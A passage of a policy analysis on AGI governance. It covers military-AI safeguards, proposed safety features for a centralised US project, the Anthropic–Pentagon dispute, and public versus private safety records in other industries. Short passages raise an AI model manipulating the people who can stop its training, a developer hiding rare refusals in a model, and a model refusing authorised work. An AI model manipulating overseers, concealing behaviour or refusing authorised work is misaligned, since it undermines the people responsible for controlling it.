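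A rule that military AI must obey the law is hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and an AI system may lack the information to decide who is right. Commanders may also refuse to buy weapons that can reject orders. Forethought therefore also suggests simpler limits, such as banning autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and giving every system a remote off switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

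Wider access also makes theft and misuse more likely, so Forethought would give different people access to different AI abilities. Many people could have AI that gives strategic advice, while hacking tools would go first to those who defend important computers. Several government bodies would oversee weapons research, and no company could do that research alone.

One objection is that a leader who wants power will simply remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some are hard to remove unnoticed, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy chance arose. The second point is persuasive. A president who would never plan a coup might still, after losing an election, misuse an army that already obeyed only him. The first point holds only if the people who notice can act. A judge found the dismissals of inspectors general unlawful, for example, but the inspectors did not get their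 jobs back.

Forethought advises against a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Centralisation would leave no outsider with AI good enough to check the project's models. It would also make the government depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty or a security flaw could affect all its systems at once. This argument counts against a private monopoly as much as a government one. If centralisation happens anyway, Forethought would prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation, with oversight from courts, legislators and ideally allied countries.

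### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safety features in case it does:

1. Technical staff would have channels for urgent warnings and for dissent.
2. Staff and leaders could pause training in an emergency.
3. A board of experts would approve or refuse major steps.
4. Auditors would check the project's safety work, while a separate team estimated the risk of catastrophe.
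5. A division for intelligence and crisis planning would track rivals' progress and prepare for emergencies.
6. A separate project would develop ways to verify international limits on AI.
7. A plan for automated research would limit how much authority AI systems could have and how far they could speed up the work.

The AGI board is the main check. Her closest model for its membership is the body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. That body has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. It can only give advice, whereas the AGI board's decisions would be binding.

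Before each important stage, such as training a model or using it inside the project, the technical team would have to present evidence that it was safe to proceed. Approval would require more than a simple majority of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that such evidence may not exist for very advanced models, in which case the project would have to wait.

Even a junior researcher could stop a training run by going to a single designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it learned to manipulate people. Senior staff would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would decide whether to resume. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. A saboteur could also easily use the rule to cause a delay, but only a brief one unless senior staff agreed to extend it.

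She suggests that a special inspector general carry out the audits, like the one Congress created to examine spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction, because ordinary inspectors lack the technical skill. She would also strengthen the law that protects whistleblowers among government contractors. It now covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. A proposal she cites would instead protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

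These features would do more to prevent an accident than a coup, and Hastings-Woodhouse says that the danger of concentrated power is largely outside her scope. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and leave decisions about its strategic uses to others. A model that perfectly obeyed a president who wanted to stay in office illegally might pass every technical test. The board's independence is also uncertain. She bases it partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, and Trump dismissed one of that commission's members in June 2025.

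She does want the project to prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention would work only if the army did not depend on the project's AI. If the people attempting the coup had already supplied the army's robots, they might control the robots sent to stop them.

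## Capture by national interests and by companies

A national AGI project could be honest, competent and fully accountable at home and still be bad for most of the world, because it would affect everyone but answer to one country. An institution is captured when it is steered toward one group's interests and away from those it ought to serve. If AGI ought to serve humanity, a state project is partly captured from the start. Whether this favors companies depends on how independent they are of the same state. Companies can also capture the governments that should supervise them.

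### Why a state would put its own nation first

Leaders keep their jobs by satisfying their own citizens or, in an autocracy, their own party and army. Foreigners cannot vote them out and can rarely sue them. Suppose that hurrying an American project adds a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1 per cent of the people in every country. The expected toll is about 80,000 deaths worldwide, about 3,400 of them American. A government that counted only its own citizens would ignore 96 per cent of the harm, while its country would gain most of the military advantage of finishing first.

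A company that cared only about its shareholders might ignore even more of the harm from AI than a government would. But a company with customers all over the world has some commercial reason to stay on good terms with them. The armed forces would probably help to fund and guard a state project, and they would judge it mainly by the advantage it gave them over a rival.

Rivals would respond to such a project, perhaps by speeding up their own work, as the analysis of racing suggests, or by trying to sabotage the project, as the United States and Israel reportedly did to Iran's nuclear programme. Either response would give more influence to people in the country running it who wanted to hurry.

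A government could try to avoid this by presenting its project as an effort on behalf of everyone, recruiting foreign researchers and publicly promising not to use AGI in certain ways. Such promises would be more believable from a coalition of governments. But so far, American officials have talked mostly about staying ahead of China, while the companies at least talk about benefiting humanity.

Companies are not neutral either, because they operate under their home state's laws and sell to its army. Their leaders often openly take that state's side. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries was of "existential importance", and that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party.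 *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a similar argument by Altman from 2024, that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. Such statements please officials in Washington, but the lost revenue suggests that Anthropic's is sincere.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a company and its home state disagree. The two worked together well until the autumn of 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military customers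 allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

The Pentagon thought the law and elected leaders should set the limits on military operations, and a supplier should not add its own. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand did not apply only to Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under-secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. Having to call would be a serious drawback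 during a battle.

Amodei thought that a promise to obey the law gave people too little protection from surveillance, because agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer to help make them more reliable.

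When the two sides met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

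Amodei called Hegseth's threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as indispensable. Hegseth could consistently make both threats, since they were alternatives. But an official who really feared sabotage by a supplier probably wouldn't consider forcing it to keep supplying him.

### What followed

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun removing Claude.

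The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower, excluding the company from contracts involving national-security systems. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

Officials did not behave as though they feared sabotage. On 4 March, two days after writing a memorandum that described Anthropic as an unacceptable security threat, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

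The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Their rulings came a month apart and reached opposite results.

| | Federal trial court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law that the Pentagon used | A 2010 provision on the Pentagon's national-security systems | A 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
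| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised work |
| Effect | Blocks that designation and the wider bans | The Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors using it in Pentagon work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Trump and Hegseth's actions violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. She called the evidence for the designation slim. All of the government's reasoning was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. He argued that the risk was growing partly because Anthropic had become more hostile in the press. He also claimed that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later backed away from this claim and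 accepted that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes Lin's view that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if officials had asked.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but thought the designation depended on the company's actions rather than its motives. The judges pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. This is a reasonable concern about future models, though the company cannot change one that the Pentagon is already running. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving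 it, but a developer might hide a refusal that appeared only in rare circumstances, and finding it would be much like finding a secret loyalty. However, the government's evidence did not explain why its tests would fail, and any other supplier could also hide a refusal.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to Anthropic's request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit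 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open then.

### How far the company could resist

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Any veto it had was weak, because Anthropic could not see what officials asked Claude or shut the model down once the Pentagon had it. The two limits on Claude's use were promises in a contract, and the company might never have learned of a breach. Its power to refuse to train or supply a new model is much stronger and matters more for AGI, but a government that can punish a company for keeping two contract terms could also punish it for refusing to build something.

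Anthropic kept its conditions, at a cost it estimates at billions of dollars in lost business. But this did little to restrain the government, which could buy from other companies. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

The dispute is also a poor example of a company defending humanity against its own nation. The limit on surveillance covered only Americans, so someone in Brazil or India would have gained nothing from it, and Amodei said he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The limit on autonomous weapons could protect people anywhere, but the company expected it to become less necessary as the technology improved.

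Still, private ownership made some difference. A company has its own lawyers and money, and can take the government to court and sometimes win. The head of a Pentagon laboratory who refused the same demand could expect to be fired. The reply that companies are subject to their home state is largely correct, but they are still more independent than a government department.

### Closer ties between companies and armies

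Most AI companies have grown closer to their home governments without being threatened. Bego, of the research institute Chatham House, calls this "patriotic tech". In 2018, Google employees walked out after learning that the company was helping Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up the military's use of AI. Google then limited its involvement. By 2026, several large American technology companies were openly taking part. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, published a manifesto that year declaring that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to help defend the nation.

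This change came about partly because defence budgets have grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and armies are now eager to buy commercial technology. Some executives also believe in supporting the military, while others may fear what the state will do if they refuse. Futurism reported that in March 2026 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned other AI companies that they would cause their own nationalisation if they took away office jobs and also refused to support the military.

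The trend also appears in China and Europe. China's official doctrine of "civil-military fusion" is that private companies should help modernise the army. Bego reports that the army is deploying models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, across its organisation and using them in experiments with autonomous drones. This is compatible with The Cairo Review's finding that Chinese developers have no deep role in the military industry, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the army can use them without the company's help. A co-founder of the defence company Helsing wants Europe to build its own systems, partly so that Europeans can decide how much autonomy to give them.

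Bego warns that companies and governments could come to depend on each other so much that both feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush out harmful systems. Governments may also feel obliged to relax rules for companies they consider vital to national security, or to rescue them from bankruptcy. In return, governments can use these companies against other countries. In early 2025, the Trump administration reportedly threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, unless it signed a minerals deal.

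If this continues, leaving AI development to companies will protect the rest of the world less and less from one nation's interests. It may even be worse than government development in one respect, because a state that acts through a company can deny responsibility for what the company does.

### The phone calls of 21 May

Companies can also influence the state. On 21 May 2026, hours before Trump was due to sign the order on previewing new models, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks called him to argue that the order's 90-day review would slow American developers down against China, according to Buntz. Trump called off the signing, and on 2 June he signed a nearly identical order that cut the voluntary review to 30 days.

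Musk and Zuckerberg each run a company that develops frontier AI, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Developers can gain from a shorter review because it lets them sell new models sooner without appearing uncooperative. That does not prove capture, since officials should listen to people who understand the technology, and Trump had his own reasons for wanting to stay ahead of China.

The argument that changed the order was weak, however, because a company losing ground to a Chinese rival could have skipped the review. The callers may have feared that the government would punish companies that skipped it, which was reasonable after its treatment of Anthropic, but they could have asked for protection from punishment instead of a shorter review. It is also unclear whether anyone who wanted a longer review had the same chance to speak to the president that day.

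The industry was not united, since Amodei has called for regulation of all the American frontier companies. In less than three months, the administration blacklisted his company and, after calls from the heads of two competitors, changed an order. This looks more like a few people influencing the president than an industry capturing the state. Those people would presumably still have access to a president who ran a government AGI project.

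### Lobbying and election money

American law makes some of this influence visible by requiring companies with their own lobbyists to report regularly what they spend on lobbying the federal government, and political committees to name their larger donors. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Anthropic reported $720,000 for 2024. Meta reported about $24 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

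Election spending can be much larger. Federal filings show that Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, most of it to help elect Trump. He had many business interests in Washington, so only part of this spending can have been about AI. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI and announced more than $100 million in funding. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Announced sums are weaker evidence of spending than filings, because donors may pay late or not at all.

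These figures don't show what the money achieved. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, and Anthropic was funding one side while OpenAI's president funded the other. Filings also leave out some of the most effective influence. A chief executive who occasionally calls the US president does not usually count as a lobbyist, so the calls of 21 May could have changed national policy without adding to reported lobbying spending.

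Companies would still lobby if the state ran the project. They would compete to supply it with chips, data centres and engineers, and the winners would have a strong interest in keeping it going, as weapons manufacturers do with expensive military programmes. The project might be easier to capture than a regulator, because it would have far more money to hand out.

### Public shareholdings

Some politicians and companies want the state to own part of the AI industry. OpenAI reportedly hoped that offering a 5 per cent stake would reduce political pressure in Washington. CNBC, quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), valued the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Trump has said that the public would become "very rich" if AI companies gave something back. This stake would be worth about $125 per person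 if it were shared equally among about 340 million Americans.

Sanders's proposed fund would get its shares through a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock. Companies that spend more than they earn could pay it because it would require no cash. A company with 100 million shares could give the fund half the company by issuing it another 100 million, which would halve the existing owners' stake. At the same valuation, half of OpenAI would be worth about $1,250 per American.

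Kalash cites reports that India's government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for its support for domestic developers. Kalash thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that a state that helps create a valuable company could ask for part of its value. That is easier to justify than taking shares from a company that is trying to avoid political trouble.

It is hard to say who would be capturing whom in the OpenAI deal. Techdirt, which is hostile to the idea, argues that Trump is demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Kalash says a small stake could be political insurance for them, since it may cost less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. These accounts could both be accurate. Either way, the company gives up shares for better treatment, and the public may get weaker supervision of the company.

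### Shareholder, customer and regulator

A state that owned shares in an AI company, bought its models and regulated it would have conflicting interests. Suppose a regulator wants to block a dangerous model and expects this to reduce the developer's value by $100 billion. The state would lose $5 billion on a 5 per cent stake and $50 billion on a 50 per cent stake. If its army was waiting for the model, the state would have a second reason to allow its release. It might also be tempted to regulate the company's competitors more strictly.

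Kalash proposes several firewalls to keep these roles apart:

- A separate public fund would hold the shares, instead of a ministry that regulates or buys AI.
- The fund would have limited votes or none, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial brief.
- The government would gain no special power over what the models say.
- Independent regulators and courts would apply the same safety, liability and competition laws to every company.
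- Companies would compete openly for public contracts, and auditors could check the records.
- The state would not promise to rescue the company if it failed.

These rules would reduce the conflict, but they would also remove most of the control that some supporters of public ownership want. A fund without votes cannot stop a dangerous project. Sanders wants the government to have voting shares and board seats so that it can, but this would bring the conflict back. Public shareholding can therefore share the profits from AI at fairly low risk or give the state more control over AI development, but it is hard to do both.

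Firewalls also depend on leaders who respect them. A president who unlawfully dismissed inspectors general might pressure a fund's manager too. Voters could also apply pressure. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and Kalash mentions this as a model for AI. If Americans came to rely on a similar payment from AI companies, a politician who wanted to pause development would have to explain to them why their payments would shrink.

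Kalash also suggests returns that do not depend on a company's share price. In exchange for public support, a company could provide cheap computing for universities, pay for retraining workers or submit its models for safety testing. Such returns would give the state much less reason to protect the company's profits.

### Foreign trust

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, warned in June that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government. He compared this with American distrust of the Chinese company Huawei. Simon Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, made a related point to Buntz before Trump spoke about public stakes. Koser expects European companies and governments to feel more comfortable with a European supplier, such as the French developer Mistral, as AI becomes a matter of national security.

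Marcus probably exaggerates. The French, German and Spanish governments own shares in the aircraft maker Airbus, and airlines worldwide buy its planes. But customers have more reason to worry about who controls an AI model than about who owns an aircraft maker, because they might use the model to read private letters or advise their government.

The distrust has also begun without any public shareholding. In a March 2026 poll that Bego cites, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that the US government could suddenly restrict their access to important digital services. Their concern is justified, since the US government restricted access to Fable 5 without owning any of Anthropic. A small non-voting stake would add little to its power to restrict access, but foreign customers might still see the stake as a sign that the government intended to use that power.

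## Safety records of public and private operators in other industries

No government is publicly known to have built a frontier model, so governments' accident records in frontier AI cannot be compared with companies'. Switzerland's Apertus is a public-sector model, but it is far less capable than the leading companies' models and has had little chance to cause a serious accident. The closest evidence comes from industries where governments and companies run similar dangerous facilities, such as power stations, water systems and prisons.

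### Why ownership might affect safety

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the best-known economic account of when a state should run a service itself. A government can own a prison and employ a manager, or it can pay a contractor who controls the building. If a contract could specify everything, the choice would not matter, because the government could demand the same conduct from either. But nobody can list in advance every way to save money or improve a prison, so whoever owns it decides what the contract leaves open.

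In the model, a manager puts effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality, both measured in money. The benefit to society, B, and the manager's running cost, C, are then:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service. The manager puts effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and effort i into improvements, which are worth β(i) after paying for them. Society does best if the manager chooses e and i to maximise −b(e) + c(e) + β(i) − e − i.

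A private manager can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving, and the government suffers the damage. To be paid for an improvement he has to negotiate with the government, and the two split the gain equally. He therefore maximises:

c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. The government could also replace him and still use some of his ideas, so he can bargain only over the fraction λ of their value that depends on him. He gets half of that, and maximises:

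(λ/2)[−b(e) + c(e) + β(i)] − e − i

Only the public manager's payoff includes the damage b(e) that cost cutting does to quality. But he receives at most half the value of any improvement he makes, so he does too little to cut costs or improve quality. The private manager also improves quality too little, though never less than the public one, and he cuts costs too much. Private operation is therefore always cheaper in this model, but its quality may be better or worse.

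### A worked example

Suppose that λ is ½, c(e) is 8√e and β(i) is 4√i. Each unit of cost-cutting effort does one unit of damage in the harmful case, so b(e) = e, and none in the harmless case, so b(e) = 0. Each manager adds effort until the reward for one more unit of effort falls to one. The private manager therefore cuts costs until 4/√e = 1, so e = 16. The public manager in the harmful case cuts costs until ¼(4/√e − 1) = 1, so e = 0.64.

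| | Harmful, private | Harmful, public | Harmless, private | Harmless, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting effort, e | 16 | 0.64 | 16 | 1 |
| Saving, c(e) | 32 | 6.4 | 32 | 8 |
| Damage, b(e) | 16 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality effort, i | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Quality gain, β(i) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Net gain to society | 3 | 6.87 | 19 | 8.75 |

The net gain is the saving plus the quality gain, minus the damage and both efforts. Public ownership produces a larger net gain than private ownership when cost-cutting is harmful (6.87 versus 3), but a smaller one when it is harmless (8.75 versus 19). The private manager behaves the same way in both cases because he does not bear the damage.

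Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from cost-cutting never exceeds the savings. This assumption is too favorable to private ownership when a technology could cause a catastrophe. If each unit of cost-cutting effort in the example did two units of damage, private ownership would leave society 13 units worse off than the basic service alone, while public ownership would still bring a gain of 5.75 units.

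### From prisons to AI

The prison evidence available in 1997 was limited but consistent with the theory. Private prisons cost perhaps 10 per cent less per prisoner, mostly because they paid guards less. Over 15 months, a privately run prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, though the prisons may have counted injuries differently. In New Jersey, the company ESMOR staffed an immigration detention centre partly with former warehouse guards. During a riot in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also undertrained its staff, in breach of its contract, which the government had done little to enforce.

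Advanced AI resembles two military activities about which Hart and colleagues reach opposite conclusions. They favour private companies for designing weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and a buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. But they think the state should run the armed forces, because a company that owned nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them, or even to use them, unless the government paid. A disloyal general could make the same threats, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it might have to wait for a company to break its contract, which could be too late.

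Current AI models are closer to the weapons case, since a buyer can test much of what they do. AGI that gave its owner great military power would be closer to the armed forces. Even then, the argument is about who should control the finished system. It does not follow that a state should do the research, since states already own missiles that private firms designed.

The model also fits AI imperfectly. The government is the prison's only customer, whereas AI companies sell to millions of people. Competition can discipline a private supplier if its customers can judge quality, but customers can rarely judge an AI system's safety. More importantly, Hart and colleagues assume that the manager and the government can both see the damage, though they could not prove it in court. A public manager takes account of the damage only because officials would raise it in the bargaining. If nobody can see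 a fault in an AI system, public ownership loses much of this advantage.

Politics can also distort the choice between public and private operation. In an extension of the model, a corrupt politician privatises too much, because a contractor with a secure contract can pay a larger bribe than an employee whom the government can dismiss. A politician who wants to give jobs to supporters keeps too much in public hands.

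### Public and private facilities under the same laws

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) is the best large comparison of public and private American facilities that do similar work under the same rules. Its Clean Air Act records cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, of which governments owned 11 and 18 per cent respectively. Its Safe Drinking Water Act records cover 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned about 89 per cent of these utilities.

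They adjusted for differences such as a facility's size, its earlier violations and the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county. The table gives their estimates for otherwise similar facilities.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
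| Drinking-water violations affecting health | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty or warning after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Private operators did better in all of the first four rows, but some of the gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were breaking clean-air rules in an average year, and public ownership added about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included all kinds of large air polluters, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They consider this comparison less reliable because it includes facilities as different as city incinerators and private aluminium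 smelters.

The evidence on penalties is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests, since only one of the three differences is statistically significant. They correctly reply that the differences really occurred, because the data cover almost every facility. But chance can produce differences even in complete records, and a 3 per cent gap may not help predict how regulators will behave in future.

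An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008) concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's detailed results do show several differences by ownership, and that these results broadly agree with their own once the different methods are taken into account.

Their explanation for the gap is political. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to customers, while the manager of a public plant has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Fines are also less effective against public bodies, because the public pays them. The regulator cannot credibly threaten to close a city's only water supplier or, in their example, to put the US Navy out of business for polluting.

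Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal and administrative battles over its Tellico Dam, which conflicted with the Endangered Species Act. Congress then exempted the dam from the act. In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had already concluded that people who want strong regulation might do better to leave day-to-day operations to private operators.

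Public utilities may also comply less often because they inherited older pipes or harder places to serve, and the adjustments for these differences are rough. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) quotes Konisky's view that privatisation is not the only remedy. Governments could also give public facilities more help and stronger incentives to obey the law.

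### Nuclear plants after price regulation

Before the late 1990s, utilities owned all commercial nuclear reactors in the United States, and regulators set the prices they could charge. As many states opened their electricity markets to competition, the utilities transferred 48 of the 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the transfers, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money.

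Her study mainly measures what happens when a reactor passes from a private owner with regulated prices to a private owner that sells in a competitive market, not from government to private ownership. The sellers were "public utilities", but in American usage that term includes private companies that serve the public at regulated prices, and most of the sellers were such companies. A few of the reactors did have government owners before the sale, including two that belonged to the New York Power Authority.

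Hausman compared the change in safety at the transferred reactors with the change at those that stayed with utilities. The comparison was needed because safety was improving across the industry. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, American reactors had more than 500 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1985 and about 50 in 2007. If, for example, shutdowns fell from 1 to 0.4 a year at transferred reactors and from 1 to 0.5 at the others, only the extra fall of 0.1 would be due to the transfer.

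In an article about the research, Hausman (2014) reports fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, as well as less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The declines are still striking because other researchers found that the same transfers raised output by about 10 percentage points, and a reactor that runs more has more opportunities to go wrong.

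Hausman's explanation is that a running reactor in a competitive market earned large profits, so its owner lost a great deal of money whenever a safety problem shut it down. Regulated utilities had less to lose because they could recover their costs through prices. This incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that owners would be less careful under weaker rules, and that an owner about to close a plant anyway might skip repairs. She also cannot tell from her data whether the risk of a catastrophe fell. She assumes that it rises and falls with the smaller events.

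A replication has since weakened the finding. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller and less statistically significant reduction in unplanned emergency shutdowns. The reduction was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same volume of the journal.

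Competition probably did not make American reactors less safe, but the claim that it made them safer is not reliable. The weaker conclusion is still useful evidence against the idea that the profit motive always leads to carelessness, though it applies to an industry in which inspectors can stop a company's income.

### Naval reactors

The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors since 1955, when the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power. It reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, supported part of this account. It found no significant deficiencies at the Navy programme's laboratories and training sites, though it had repeatedly criticised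 other Department of Energy nuclear facilities.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme until 1982, interviewed officers personally and held engineers responsible for their own work. His successors serve eight-year terms, unusually long for a military post, so they are more likely to still be in charge if their decisions go wrong. They control the reactors from design to disposal. The programme mostly regulates itself, which makes it a counterexample to Wilson and Rachal's pessimism.

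The Navy's claim covers only reactor accidents. It has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, with a total of 228 people aboard. Investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss, but *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down during the emergency and left the submarine without the power to surface. The Navy's record also cannot rule out a modest risk. Even with no accidents in 7,000 reactor-years, the true rate could be about one per 2,300 reactor-years, or one accident about every 23 years in a fleet of 100 reactors.

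State ownership cannot explain the success of the US Navy's reactor programme, because other armed forces did much worse. In 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. That year, the reactor cooling system also failed on the Soviet submarine K-19, and eight of the crew died of radiation within weeks. Another Soviet submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling in 1985 and killed ten people. The US Navy also relied heavily on private companies, which built its reactors and ran its laboratories under close supervision. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a demanding government customer with its own skilled engineers, which most governments do not yet have.

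### Hanford

The Manhattan Project built the Hanford site in Washington state during the Second World War to make plutonium. Its last production reactor closed in 1987. The site has 177 underground tanks, which held about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste. By the official count, 67 of them have leaked or probably leaked, about a million gallons in total. In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that the remaining clean-up would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion.

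Some of the pollution was deliberate. In December 1949, operators released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air in an experiment, reportedly to help the Air Force learn to detect Soviet plutonium plants. They did not warn people living downwind. The public learned of the experiment in 1986, when the Department of Energy published thousands of pages of old documents.

Companies ran Hanford for the government, so it was not a purely public failure. Private greed doesn't explain the failure either, since DuPont, the first operator, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs, and the government protected it from claims for damage. The pressure came from the state, which wanted plutonium quickly and put off dealing with the waste. For decades the government body in charge of production also oversaw its own safety, and secrecy kept neighbours and most of Congress from objecting.

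Outside scrutiny came late. In 1988 Congress created the advisory safety board whose membership Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model for her AGI board. In 1989, after contamination had been building up for more than 40 years, the Department of Energy signed a clean-up agreement with Washington state and the Environmental Protection Agency. The department also shared responsibility for naval reactors with the Navy, so two programmes under largely the same political leaders can have very different records.

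### Sverdlovsk

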